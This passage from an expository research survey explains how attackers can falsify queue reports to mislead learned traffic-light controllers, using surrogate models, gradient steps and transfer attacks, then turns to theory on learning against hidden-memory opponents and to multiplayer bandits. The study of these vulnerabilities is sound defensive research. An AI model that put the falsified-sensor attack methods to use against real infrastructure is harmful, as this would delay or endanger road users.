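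The attacker that Saleh and colleagues describe could also be a compromised device that reports the queues for the whole approach, or a transmitter that uses several invented identities. They do not claim that one car with one valid identity could pose as ten.

### Fitting and using the surrogate

The attacker first watches the light under normal traffic, repeatedly recording the numbers for its own approach and the phase the light selected. It then trains a neural network to predict the phase from the numbers. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it requires neither rewards nor access to the light's weights.

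The resulting surrogate predicted the light's choice correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a surrogate trained on all 16 numbers. It does worse because the light also responds to queues on the other three approaches, which the attacker cannot see.

To choose a false report, the attacker starts from the honest one and uses the surrogate to predict the most likely phase. It then calculates how the surrogate's prediction would change if the reported queues were slightly longer, and adjusts the report to make that phase less likely. After a few such adjustments, always within the cap, the attacker sends the report to the real light. In a selfish version, the attacker instead adjusts the report to make green more likely for its own approach.

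### Why a false report carries over

A report that misleads the surrogate may not mislead the light, but there is evidence that false inputs that work on one policy often work on another. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found that inputs designed to mislead one game-playing policy also misled others trained for the same game. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) proposed imitating a hidden policy, designing false inputs against the imitation, and then trying them on the original.

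Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived a formula for when this works in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. Let g be the gradient of the target's error, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input increases the error fastest. Let θ be the angle between this gradient and the surrogate's. If the attacker makes a small change of size ε in the direction that the surrogate recommends, the target's error rises by approximately

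ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ measures how sensitive the target is. If both gradients point the same way, the change has its full effect. At an angle of 60 degrees it has half the effect, and at 90 degrees none. The surrogate must also be stable, since a model that changes a lot when trained on slightly different data may recommend a direction that works only on itself.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on programs that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained the surrogates on different images from those used for the targets, without using the targets' outputs. Simpler models generally made better surrogates, and they worked about as well when trained on a fifth of the data.

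This helps explain why a surrogate with an accuracy of 79 per cent can be good enough. Accuracy measures how often it predicts the right phase from an honest report, but the attack depends on whether it predicts how the controller's choice changes when a queue gets longer. A surrogate may often pick the wrong phase because it cannot see the other roads, yet still correctly predict that a longer queue gets more green time.

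### What each level of knowledge achieved

In the results below, the attacker can invent at most ten vehicles per lane, except in the last row, where the realistic limits do not apply.

| Attacker | What it knows about the light | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 5.3 s |
| Random inflation | Nothing | 9.8 s |
| Greedy rule, always the maximum | Nothing | 17.5 s |
| Surrogate, own approach only | Its visible choices | 15.4 s |
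| Surrogate, all approaches | Its visible choices | 16.7 s |
| White box, same limits | Its weights and gradients | 17.0 s |
| White box, free to alter any number up or down | Its weights and gradients | 56.4 s |

The two white-box results come from a separate set of ten runs, in which the surrogate with the restricted view reached 16.4 seconds. Full access to the light therefore added only 0.6 seconds, which could be due to chance. The greedy rule, which uses no information about the light, did at least as much damage as the surrogate.

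The greedy rule also misreported more often than the surrogate, at every decision rather than at 77 per cent of them. The surrogate caused 83 per cent as much additional waiting as the greedy rule, so most of the difference between them may reflect how often they misreported.

Saleh and colleagues say that random inflation fails because it spreads the invented vehicles instead of concentrating them, but how many it invents may matter more. When they raised the cap to 20 vehicles per lane, random inflation produced an average wait of 16.2 seconds, close to the greedy rule's result with a cap of ten. If the random numbers were spread evenly between zero and the cap, both attackers would have invented about ten vehicles per lane on average.

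Even with 20 vehicles per lane, the greedy rule raised the average wait to 28.4 seconds, still below the fixed timetable's 38.9 seconds. Switching off the learned light would have lengthened the average wait at this junction, though drivers on the neglected roads might still have preferred the timetable.

### One obvious direction

The limits on the attacker explain why knowledge helped so little. When changes are small and each number has its own cap, the most effective lie changes every number that matters by the full amount allowed. An attacker that can move all 16 numbers up or down has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations of directions to choose from, so it needs some knowledge of the light to choose well.

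The realistic attacker can only lengthen two queues. It either leaves each one alone or raises it to the cap, which gives four combinations. Raising both is the obvious guess, even without observing the light, because a light trained to shorten queues will usually give more green time to longer ones.

The experiment does not show how much an unrestricted attacker gains from knowing the controller. The attacker that produced the 56.4-second wait had more freedom and full access to the light, and Saleh and colleagues did not test an uninformed attacker with the same freedom.

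The white-box result is also not an upper limit on the delay an attacker could cause by knowing the controller. The attack is designed to change the light's choice of phase at each decision, which is only a rough substitute for maximizing total delay over the run. That may be why the greedy rule could match it. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning to maximize total delay might use the same knowledge better.

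### Who waits longer

| Attacker | Average wait on its own approach | Average wait on the other approaches |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Random inflation | 1.1 s | 9.2 s |
| Surrogate | 1.7 s | 14.8 s |
| Greedy rule | 2.1 s | 18.3 s |

With the surrogate, the attacker's approach had a green light 66 per cent of the time instead of 46 per cent. The light changed phase less often and spent less time on yellow, so the added delay came from giving green to the wrong road.

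Saleh and colleagues argue that the surrogate remains useful because it lets the attacker choose between disrupting traffic and favouring its own approach. This is plausible, since the greedy rule has only one setting, but they do not report separate waiting times for the two versions. They present the disruptive version as the main attack, yet attribute the split in delay between the approaches to the selfish one. Every method that inflated the queues in most decisions, including random inflation, moved delay onto the other roads, so the table does not show that this shift requires a surrogate.

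Causing delay and benefiting from it are different goals. The greedy rule caused the most delay but shortened the wait on its own approach by only a tenth of a second, whereas random inflation halved it. The greedy rule may have helped so little because the two lanes sometimes need different phases, and maximum reports from both would hide which one has cars waiting.

The drivers on the attacker's approach waited only 2.2 seconds before the attack, so no attack could save them much time. Still, learning the hidden policy could be more useful to a selfish group than to one that only wants to cause delay. Testing this would require separate results for the selfish surrogate to compare with those of the unlearned rules.

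### When the useful lie is harder to guess

Knowledge of the controller should help more when the best action isn't obvious. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of a small robot that drives around an indoor track. The robot's controller receives 130 numbers, most of which encode a compressed camera image, and the attack could raise or lower each one slightly.

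Random changes had no measurable effect. The robot broke its speed or turning limits in about 8 per cent of steps, compared with 9 per cent without an attack, and never left the track. An attack based on a surrogate made the robot leave the track in 17 of 19 runs. Here, unlike at the Cologne junction, the attacker needed some information about how the controller behaves.

Access to the controller's inner workings had a less consistent effect. Fan and colleagues measured the share of each run that the robot spent breaking its limits or lost after leaving the track. Access to the controller's gradients raised this share from 34.7 to 83.9 per cent for a simpler attack method and from 65.2 to 81.9 per cent for their own. The second difference is small enough to be due to chance in so few runs.

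In simulated tests, Fan and colleagues built the surrogate from recordings of a different controller that performed the same task as the target. This led to about as much damage as using the target's own recordings, with a median ratio of 1.03. Keeping a controller's weights and behaviour secret might therefore give an operator little protection if similar controllers are available to study.

Random changes did more harm in the simulations than on the real robot. The surrogate-based attack beat random changes in 12 of 15 combinations of task and permitted change size, but it did worse than them on some tasks when only small changes were allowed.

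A surrogate can also show an attacker which inputs matter. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* examined a traffic controller called I-SIG, which calculates its timings with a fixed procedure instead of learning them. The surrogate was trained on about 2,200 decisions from 30 hours of simulated traffic. It showed that two inputs were important: the number of approaching vehicles and their estimated arrival times. When the surrogate controlled the light, total delay was only 1.5 per cent higher than with I-SIG.

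With the surrogate's help, one invented vehicle per decision with a well-chosen arrival time increased the total delay by 19 per cent, almost as much as the 23 per cent caused by up to ten invented vehicles chosen to change the vehicle counts. A simple greedy rule would not reveal how much the timing of a single vehicle matters. The study did not test an uninformed attacker, so it is unknown how much of the damage depended on the surrogate.

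The contrast is even clearer in football, because a good move depends on what the opponent is about to do. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained attackers to beat fixed opponents in a simulated football game. Some attackers could see the activity inside the opponent's neural network as well as the pitch. They did as well after 5 million training steps as attackers without this access did after 50 million.

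The better-informed attackers in the football game also finished with better results. This is compatible with the earlier point that a model of the controller does not raise the best attainable return when the coalition already sees everything relevant. The better-informed attackers could see signs of the opponent's next move that were not visible on the pitch, and the others may not have found their best policy even after 50 million steps.

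### One junction and one frozen light

The comparison of knowledge levels at Cologne used only one traffic light at one junction. The scenario fixes every vehicle's departure time and route, so the random seeds probably changed only details of the driving. In separate tests, Saleh and colleagues raised and lowered the amount of traffic by 20 per cent, and the surrogate still added about eight to ten seconds to the average wait.

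They also tested five other lights trained in the same way, although they list as a limitation that all results come from one light. The surrogate raised the average wait at these five lights from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, so the main light was unusually vulnerable. They do not report how the greedy rule or the white-box attack performed there, and the methods might rank differently.

Freezing the light's policy makes the surrogate easier to learn, because a copy made once stays accurate. The light also bases each choice only on the current report. A controller whose choices depend on hidden memory can be much harder to infer.

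Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether the reports from different approaches are consistent and whether a queue has grown faster than is physically possible, but they did not test any defence. As in Monaco, such checks could make knowledge of the controller more valuable by catching the greedy lie before other lies. Repairing the data with *MDRC* reduced average travel time under attack by 6.77 per cent in simulation, but the simulated attacks could lower readings as well as raise them, instead of only inflating queues.

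## An opponent whose rule depends on a hidden memory

The traffic light in Cologne chose each phase from the latest reports alone, so an attacker could see the effect of a lie within ten seconds. A controller with a memory may react to something that happened many steps earlier, or only to one particular series of actions. Game theorists study this problem in repeated games, where an opponent takes the place of the controller and a learner plays the same game against it many times without knowing its rule.

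### A lock with a million combinations

Suppose an opponent accepts two moves, 0 and 1, and reads them in blocks of n = 20. The learner's reward is 0 until a block exactly matches the opponent's secret sequence, and 1 in every round after that. Until then, the opponent gives no sign of how close the learner is. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and each failed block rules out only one. If the opponent picked its secret at random, even the best search takes about 524,000 blocks on average, or more than 10 million moves.

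No learning algorithm can shorten this search, because the learner gets no useful feedback before the first success. In Q-learning, for example, a table that starts at zero stays at zero as long as every reward is zero. All of the difficulty comes from this missing feedback. If the opponent revealed after each move whether the move was right, the learner would know the whole sequence after one block and could open the lock with the next.

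If k colluders each have a separate copy of the lock, all with the same secret, and share what they find, they can test at most kt sequences in t blocks each. Their chance of having opened a lock by then is at most kt/2ⁿ, so they search at most k times as fast as one learner. In the worst case, 32 colluders need 32,768 blocks each instead of more than a million. The opponent can cancel this advantage by adding five moves to the secret.

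Dividing the sequences among the colluders at most halves the average time to the first success, however large the group. With 32 colluders, the first success comes after about 16,400 blocks on average if they split the sequences, compared with about 31,800 if each searches alone in a random order and tells the others only when it succeeds.

With a single shared copy, the colluders don't even get the factor of k. The lock takes one stream of moves, so they can only take turns, and the total number of blocks stays the same. If they don't take turns properly, they spoil each other's attempts. If the secret specifies a move for each of two colluders at every step, the search becomes far longer, because there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations.

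### Small machines that take long to learn

A simple rule can be very hard to learn. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the other player's move determines its next state. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang built a combination lock from such a machine for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The machine defects until the learner has played a secret sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the learner defects. A 20-move sequence needs only 21 states. With their payoffs, the learner earns at most 1 per round before the lock opens and 4 per round afterwards.

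This lock checks the most recent moves instead of separate blocks, so attempts can overlap. A de Bruijn sequence of 1,048,595 moves contains every sequence of length 20, whereas trying them block by block takes about 21 million moves. The search still doubles with every move added to the secret. Fortnow and Whang proved that, for any learner, there is some machine with n states against which the learner needs a number of rounds exponential in n.

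Given unlimited time, a learner can do as well as possible against any finite automaton, apart from losses caused by its early moves. Some automata punish a single early move forever, and the learner cannot tell in advance which move to avoid. Fortnow and Whang therefore compare the learner only with strategies that share its opening moves, which gives it a grace period for exploration.

The game also matters. In matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails, and the learner wins if the choices match. Each of the opponent's moves has a winning reply, so the opponent cannot withhold the top payoff, and the learner can tell from every loss that its prediction was wrong. Fortnow and Whang found a method for this game that learns to beat any finite automaton in a number of rounds polynomial in n.

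*Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) contrasts this with a game it calls contract. Both players choose 0 or 1, and the learner earns 1 only if both choose 1. The learner must therefore not only predict the opponent but also steer it into states where it chooses 1, because correctly predicting a 0 earns nothing.

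A greedy rule, which did well against the traffic lights, can fail badly in this game. Suppose the opponent chooses 1 only if the learner passed up a payoff in one of the last two rounds. A learner that alternates between passing up a payoff and taking one earns 1 every second round. A greedy learner takes two in a row, and the opponent then chooses 0 forever because the learner has no more payoffs to pass up. Freund and colleagues studied a family of such opponents and found an efficient method that earns at least half the best possible payoff.

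They also found that the lock is hard because it has a valuable state that the learner almost never reaches by accident. Random moves take at least a million steps on average to open the 20-move lock. The cover time of a machine is the number of random moves needed to visit all its states with probability above one half from any starting state. If the cover time is polynomial in the number of states, an efficient method can learn to play any game nearly optimally, even if the machine picks its moves partly by chance. But if chance also affects which state comes next, the problem can be intractable even for a player who knows the machine's design. Approximating the best payoff is then PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are even harder than NP-complete ones.

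### Remembering the last m rounds

Another way to limit the opponent is to assume its move depends only on the last m rounds. If the learner has A possible moves and the opponent has B, there are (AB)ᵐ possible histories of that length. The learner can treat each history as a state of a Markov decision process, because the history contains everything that affects the opponent's next move. With A = 2 and B = 3, there are 7,776 states for m = 5 and about 60 million for m = 10.

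Masoumian and Wright (2024), in *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, measure how much this costs. They use regret, which is the difference between what the best policy would have earned over T rounds and what the learner earned. If the learner has at least two moves and the opponent at least three, then for every learning algorithm there is a game and an opponent for which the regret is at least of order

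(1/m) · √( (AB)ᵐ⁻¹ · T )

This holds even if the learner knows m. Dividing by T gives the average loss per round, which shrinks slowly as the game goes on. To bring it below a given level, the learner needs a number of rounds proportional to (AB)ᵐ⁻¹/m². If one player has two moves and the other has three, each additional round of memory multiplies that number by four to six once m is at least five.

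Masoumian and Wright also give an algorithm for a learner that knows only an upper limit on m. It runs a separate learner for each possible memory length and drops any that earns less than it should if its assumed length were correct. Its regret also grows with the square root of T, multiplied by a factor that is exponential in the true m rather than the upper limit. The guarantee requires that the opponent's rule stays fixed and that no early mistake permanently lowers what the learner can earn, which excludes machines that punish forever. If the opponent reacts only to the learner's moves and not to its own, the number of histories falls to Aᵐ, which is 1,024 for two moves and m = 10.

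### Responses that change gradually

Learning is much faster if each observation also provides information about actions the learner hasn't tried. In *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents*, Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that chooses an action x. The opponent sees x and responds with b(x). The learner doesn't know b, but it knows that b is smooth, so similar actions lead to similar responses. A function called a kernel specifies how similar two actions are.

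After each round, the learner calculates a range of plausible responses to every action. It then chooses the action that would pay the most if the response turned out as favourable as its range allows. Either the action pays well, or the disappointing response narrows the range for that action and for others like it. Against a single opponent, the regret is very probably at most

4 L β √( T λ γ )

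Here L measures how strongly the learner's reward depends on the response, λ is a constant used in the estimation, and β sets the width of the ranges. The most important term is γ, the maximum information that T observations can provide about b. If b is linear with d inputs, γ grows in proportion to d log T, and for a common model of very smooth functions it grows as (log T)ᵈ⁺¹. Since β grows roughly with the square root of γ, the average loss per round tends to zero in both cases, though this can be slow when there are many inputs.

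The learner must know its own reward function, the kernel and a limit on how irregular b can be, and it must observe the response in every round, though the observation can be noisy. Without such assumptions, the average loss may not shrink to zero. Sessa and colleagues also found that modelling the opponent's response can work better than modelling the reward directly, which supports explicit inference in this setting.

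The Cologne light was easy to influence for similar reasons. It had no memory, responded quickly and usually gave more green time to a longer reported queue. The combination lock's response, by contrast, depends on 20 moves, comes only at the end, and is the same whether one move is wrong or all 20 are.

### Choosing from a known list of rules

A learner may know that the opponent follows one of a limited number of rules, for example because only a few companies make the controller. It can then play the best response to the first candidate rule until the opponent makes a move that doesn't fit that rule, and then switch to the next candidate.

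*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) shows that the learner often needs much less than a complete model of its opponent. The game is equivalent to matching pennies. There are about 1.6 billion ways to specify a machine with five states, but the learner only needs to know how the machine behaves while the learner keeps losing, because once it has found the right replies it never loses again. Machines with up to five states have at most 516 such patterns of behaviour.

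Makarov proved that a learner that is itself a finite automaton needs about 2ⁿ states to beat every n-state opponent in all but a finite number of rounds, and that 2ⁿ times a polynomial factor is enough. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, had already shown that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a machine only polynomially larger than its opponent gains no advantage in the limit. The number of states needed is less of an obstacle for a computer than it seems, because 20 bits of memory can distinguish a million states.

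Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, consider opponents that react to how often the learner used each action in the last m rounds, regardless of order. The learner knows m and a family F that contains the opponent's rule. If the rules are deterministic, the learner plays m moves after which at least two of the remaining candidates would respond differently, then eliminates every candidate that doesn't match the opponent's response. It repeats this until one candidate is left, then computes the best sequence of moves against it.

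Each test eliminates at least one candidate, so identification takes at most about m|F| rounds, where |F| is the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and m = 10, that is 990 rounds, or about 70 if every test eliminates half of the remaining candidates. A finite list is therefore little help if it is very long and each test eliminates few candidates. The 20-move locks, for example, form a known finite family, but it has a million members and a failed test eliminates only one.

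If the rules involve chance, a single response may not eliminate any candidate. Ahmadi and colleagues then compute a sequence of 2m moves for each candidate. The first m moves prepare the opponent, and the last m collect as much as possible from it. The learner treats these |F| sequences like slot machines with unknown average payouts, and uses a standard algorithm to find a good one while playing. It earns at least half the best possible payoff, minus a regret of order

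√( |F| · m · T ) + m

The learner gets only half because it counts on a reward only in every second stretch of m rounds. The square root comes from a known result for slot machines, in which choosing between K machines over N plays leads to a loss of order √(KN). Here K is |F|, N is T/2m, and each play is worth up to m, so the loss is of order m√(|F|T/2m) = √(|F|mT/2). The final m accounts for rounds left over at the end.

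With ten candidates and m = 5, the regret term is about 7,100 over a million rounds if we ignore the constant factor. This is small compared with a best payoff of, say, 500,000. Over 1,000 rounds the term is about 229, which is almost as large as the guaranteed half of a best payoff of 500, or 250.

The proof assumes payoffs between 0 and 1 and a blank action that gives both players a payoff of zero, which the learner can repeat m times to clear the opponent's memory. With many controllers, the learner has no such action. For example, a car can stay away from a junction for a while, but other cars still affect the traffic light's memory.

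### Opponents that learn

When the opponent is also learning, the problem is no longer stationary. A player who knows the opponent's learning rule could in principle plan for every change, but the planning may take too long.

Ahmadi and colleagues construct an example with an opponent that follows the leader, picking the action that would have given it the highest total reward against all the player's past moves. The player has four ordinary actions, linked to the prime numbers 11, 13, 17 and 19, and a fifth that gives a reward only if the opponent makes one particular move. The opponent makes that move only after the player has used the ordinary actions in exactly the right proportions, so that their effects on the opponent's choice cancel out. This cannot happen before round 12,901, or before round 342,890 if there is another ordinary action linked to the number 23. Even a player that knows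 everything about an ordinary learning rule may therefore need many thousands of rounds to get the reward.

They proved that, in general, finding a plan whose payoff is within any constant factor of the best is NP-hard against this opponent, even in zero-sum games. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

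In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved a similar result for multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm. It chooses each action y with probability proportional to e^(ηR(y)), where R(y) is the total reward that y would have earned so far and η sets the speed of learning. Unless P = NP, there is a constant c > 0 such that no polynomial-time planner can always get within cT of the best payoff over T rounds. The planner's average shortfall per round therefore doesn't always vanish in long games, even though the planner is given the algorithm and all the payoffs.

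The proof encodes a travelling-salesman problem in the game, so that a nearly optimal plan would reveal a nearly shortest route. It relies on a result that guaranteeing a route within about 0.2 per cent of the shortest is NP-hard, so the constant c may be small, and an efficient planner might still get most of the best payoff. The theorem also concerns the hardest games, in which the number of actions may grow with the length of the game. Assos and colleagues list easier cases, including games with two actions for each player, opponents with short memories, and certain auctions and contracts.

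The designer of a learning controller faces the reverse problem of choosing an algorithm that users will try to exploit. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) assume that the designer knows k possible sets of user preferences and how likely each is. Their method finds the best no-regret algorithm in polynomial time. A no-regret algorithm does at least as well in the long run as any single fixed action would have done against the same moves. If the controller doesn't have to be no-regret, the method is efficient only if k or the size of the game is small.

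### Partners that adapt to the learner

Colluders that learn separately face similar difficulties with each other, even if they all want to cooperate. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives a simple example. Matching the partner's action earns a reward of 2. One possible partner plays action 1 as long as the learner does, but switches permanently to a safe action with a reward of 1 if the learner ever plays action 2. Another possible partner does the same with the actions reversed. A learner that does not know which partner it has must guess, and can guarantee an average reward of only 1.5 per round instead of 2.

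One might hope to solve this by considering only forgiving partners. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner open-ended if every fixed action eventually yields its own particular average payoff, whatever the learner did earlier. But for every learning algorithm, they prove, there is an open-ended partner with which it does worse than the best fixed action. In a game with N actions where matching pays 1 and anything else pays 0, the average shortfall can be made at least arbitrarily close to

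½ · ( (N − 2)/N )²

This is 0.32 per round for ten actions and approaches one half as N grows.

The proof shows that the learner can do badly whether or not it ever stops exploring. If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the learner has probably settled, then rewards only an action that the learner was unlikely to settle on. If the learner never stops switching, the partner predicts how long the learner will stay with each action and starts to match that action only after that time has passed. For example, if the learner tries every action for 100 rounds, the partner starts to cooperate in round 101.

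Learning is possible if a trial of some fixed length is enough to judge an action, whatever happened before. Many ordinary learning algorithms do not meet this condition. A partner that responds to the learner's average past behaviour may need n rounds of new behaviour to outweigh n rounds of old behaviour, so trials must get longer as the game goes on.

The partner in the proof is designed to defeat one particular learning algorithm, and such a partner is unlikely to arise by chance. If the learner decides at random whether it will ever settle, there may be no computer program that can carry out the partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a learning program could succeed with every open-ended partner that is also a program.

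Colluders can avoid much of this difficulty if one designer trains them together, but the designer has no such control over the system they are trying to influence.

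## Radios that must not pick the same channel

The multiplayer bandit problem is a simple setting for studying competition between allies. M players repeatedly choose among K options of unknown quality, and players who pick the same option at the same time all get nothing. Researchers usually describe the players as radios and the options as channels. One designer programs all the radios to send as many messages as possible as a group, and no controller reacts to what they do. But the radios cannot communicate with each other to settle which one uses which channel.

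The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. Boursier and Perchet (2022) explain in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* that most interest in the problem comes from cognitive radio, a proposed technology that would let devices find and use frequencies that licence holders leave idle.

Number the channels from best to worst, and let μ_k be the chance that a message on channel k gets through if only one radio uses it. The group does best with one radio on each of the M best channels. Its regret over T rounds is the number of messages it loses compared with that arrangement:

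R(T) = T · (μ₁ + … + μ_M) − expected number of messages that get through

Suppose two radios have three channels with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The best arrangement delivers 1.4 messages per round. If one radio uses the third channel instead of the second, the group loses 0.4 messages per round. If both use the best channel, the group loses all 1.4. A collision here is worse than one in the competition for green time, where one of two rival colluders still gets through.

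### Two radios and two channels

If two radios each pick one of two channels at random, they collide half the time. Suppose they pick again after every collision and keep their channels once they have separated. They collide in all of the first n rounds with probability 1/2ⁿ. They need two rounds on average to separate, so they waste one round on average and lose two messages if both channels are perfect.

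The radios need the randomness because, without it, radios that ran the same program and had made the same observations would pick the same channel every time.

### Musical Chairs

*Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) extended this idea to any number of radios, as long as there are fewer radios than channels. Its method, Musical Chairs, assumes that a radio can tell when it has collided.

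For the first T₀ rounds, every radio picks among all K channels at random. It estimates the quality of each channel from the rounds without a collision, and the number of radios from how often it collides. A radio avoids the M − 1 others with probability (1 − 1/K)^(M−1), so if it collides in a share c of the rounds, it estimates

M ≈ 1 + log(1 − c) / log(1 − 1/K)

and rounds to the nearest whole number. With ten channels and four radios, a radio avoids the others with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and collides 27.1 per cent of the time. With five radios it would collide 34.4 per cent of the time, so it needs enough rounds to tell these rates apart.

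Each radio then picks at random among the M channels it estimates are best. The first time it avoids a collision, it stays on that channel permanently, even if another radio collides with it later. The other radio is still searching and will move on. If both moved, a channel that had already been filled would be empty again.

Rosenski and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the radios learn what they need in the first phase, and the expected regret is then at most

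M · T₀ + 2e²M²

This bound does not grow with T, because a group that has settled correctly makes no further mistakes. But the exploration can be long, because T₀ grows as 1/ε², where ε is slightly less than the gap in quality between the last channel worth using and the next one. For ten channels, four radios, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula gives about 144,000 rounds of exploration. The bound is then about 575,000 lost messages, of which the search for free channels accounts for only 236.

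The designer also has to know ε in advance. *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2017) reports that Musical Chairs performed poorly in simulations even when given nearly the exact gap. To handle radios that come and go, Rosenski and colleagues restart the method at regular intervals, using a shared clock. The regret then grows roughly with √(xT), where x is the number of arrivals and departures.

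### Collisions as messages

In Musical Chairs, each radio tests every channel itself, although its partners are collecting the same information. Boursier and Perchet (2018) showed in *SIC-MMAB* that the radios can share their results by colliding on purpose.

The radios first spread out over the K channels by the musical-chairs procedure. They then need to count themselves and agree on an order. The radio on channel k waits for 2k rounds and then moves up one channel per round until round 2K, so the radios that started on channels k and k′ collide exactly once, in round k + k′. For example, if three radios start on channels 2, 5 and 7, the one on channel 5 collides in round 7, while it is still waiting, and again in round 12, after it has started to move. Two collisions mean there are three radios. One collision while waiting means one radio started on a lower channel, so this radio is second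 in the order.

After this, the radios alternate between exploring and communicating. To explore, they move through the channels one behind the other, so they never collide. To communicate, they take turns in order. A radio sends a 1 by moving to the receiver's channel, which causes a collision, and a 0 by staying on its own channel. To send the number 5, which is 101 in binary, it collides, stays away and collides again.

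After the radios pool their results, they all drop the channels that are clearly too poor and assign those that are clearly good enough. A radio with an assigned channel stays on it. The others explore again for about twice as long.

Apart from constant factors, the regret is at most the sum of three terms:

| Source of the loss | Size |
|---|---|
| Testing channels that turn out too poor | Σ_{k>M} log T / (μ_M − μ_k) |
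| Spreading out and counting | K M log T |
| Sending results | K M³ · [log( log T / (μ_M − μ_{M+1})² )]² |

The testing term is the same as for a central planner that controls every radio. Detecting that a channel is worse than the Mth best by a gap Δ, with about a 1/T chance of error, takes about log T/Δ² tests. Each test loses Δ messages on average, so the total loss is about log T/Δ messages. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 1,400 tests and 140 lost messages. Ten radios that learn separately lose ten times as many in total, while radios that pool their results lose no more than the planner does.

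Pooling takes few rounds, even in the long run, because counts are short when written in binary. A radio can report any count up to 1,023 in ten rounds, and doubling the data makes the message only one bit longer.

Besson and Kaufmann had published a proof that decentralised radios must lose at least M times as much as a planner. Boursier and Perchet traced the contradiction to an error in that proof, which left out the information in collisions. An earlier proof had the same gap. The factor of M applies only to radios that do not use this information. According to Boursier and Perchet's survey, a later algorithm called DPE1 matches the planner's bound, including the constant, as T grows. It appoints one radio as leader, and only the leader explores. The others use the best channels known so far, and the leader contacts them only when that list changes.

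These results describe very long runs. Suppose there are four radios, a million rounds and ten channels with success rates from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. Without the unknown constants, the testing term of SIC-MMAB is about 340, the setup term about 550 and the message term about 33,000. Boursier and Perchet warn that the message term can dominate in large networks. They describe the method as "hacking" the model because the radios communicate by colliding deliberately. The method works only if all radios start at the same moment and count rounds together. They concluded that researchers should drop this assumption of synchronization unless they also allow the radios to communicate.

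### When a collision looks like a bad channel

Some radios, such as small sensors on a shared network, receive only an acknowledgement when a message gets through. If none arrives, the channel may have been poor or another radio may have been using it. A colluder at a traffic light has the same problem if it claims to be ten vehicles and still has to wait. The light may have discounted the report, or an ally on the crossing road may have got the green light.

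A success rules out a collision, so radios can still send a bit by repeating it. If a receiver is alone on a channel with success rate μ, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ. After n = (log T)/μ rounds this is at most 1/T, so a receiver with no successes can assume that another radio is colliding with it. Over a million rounds, one bit takes about 16 rounds on a channel with μ = 0.9 and 139 on one with μ = 0.1. The radios need a lower bound on the channels' success rates to know how long to wait.

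*Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (Huang, Combes and Trinh, 2022) removes this requirement by having the radios first agree on one good channel. They consider the channels one at a time. A radio that has not yet determined that the channel is good stays on it, which blocks it for the others. A radio that has determined this samples all the channels at random. If it ever succeeds on the channel being considered, no other radio is blocking that channel, so all the others must also have determined that it is good.

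With high probability, all radios agree at the same time on one channel whose success rate is at least an eighth of the best channel's. They then send all their messages through it. The loss from testing again matches the planner's, but the loss from communication now also grows with log T. Huang and colleagues did not know whether any method could reach the planner's bound under these conditions, and *Meet Me at the Arm* (2025) still lists lower bounds for this setting as an open problem.

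Sometimes a radio doesn't need to distinguish an occupied channel from a bad one. Boursier and Perchet also designed a method, DYN-MMAB, for radios that start at different times and see only their own successes. Each radio samples channels at random until it has identified the best one that is still free, then stays there. Other radios that are still exploring lower the success rates of all channels by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. A channel that another radio has occupied yields only failures, so an exploring radio rightly drops it, as it would a bad one.

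The drawback is that each radio has to learn alone, and the regret grows with the inverse square of the gaps between channels instead of the inverse. The shortcut also works only if the best response is the same under both explanations, which may not be true for the colluder at the traffic light. The best response may be to wait if an ally won the green, but to send a different report if the light discounted the first one.

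### Radios that each learn alone

Besson and Kaufmann also tested independent learning, with a standard single-player algorithm on each radio. They call this Selfish, although the radios have no wish to harm each other. Each radio gives every channel a score and picks the highest:

score = success rate so far + √( log t / 2n )

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the radio has tried the channel. The second part is a bonus for channels the radio has rarely tried. Collisions count as failures, so a crowded channel's score falls and the radios tend to spread out. In many of Besson and Kaufmann's simulations, particularly those with nine or more channels, this method did about as well as methods that also used information about collisions and the number of radios.

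But this approach can fail completely. Suppose two radios try two channels with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. They start on different channels and swap in the second round, since each has to try both. If both succeed on the good channel and fail on the bad one, their records are identical, so they calculate the same scores, pick the same channel and collide. Each records the same failure, so their records stay identical and they collide again in the next round.

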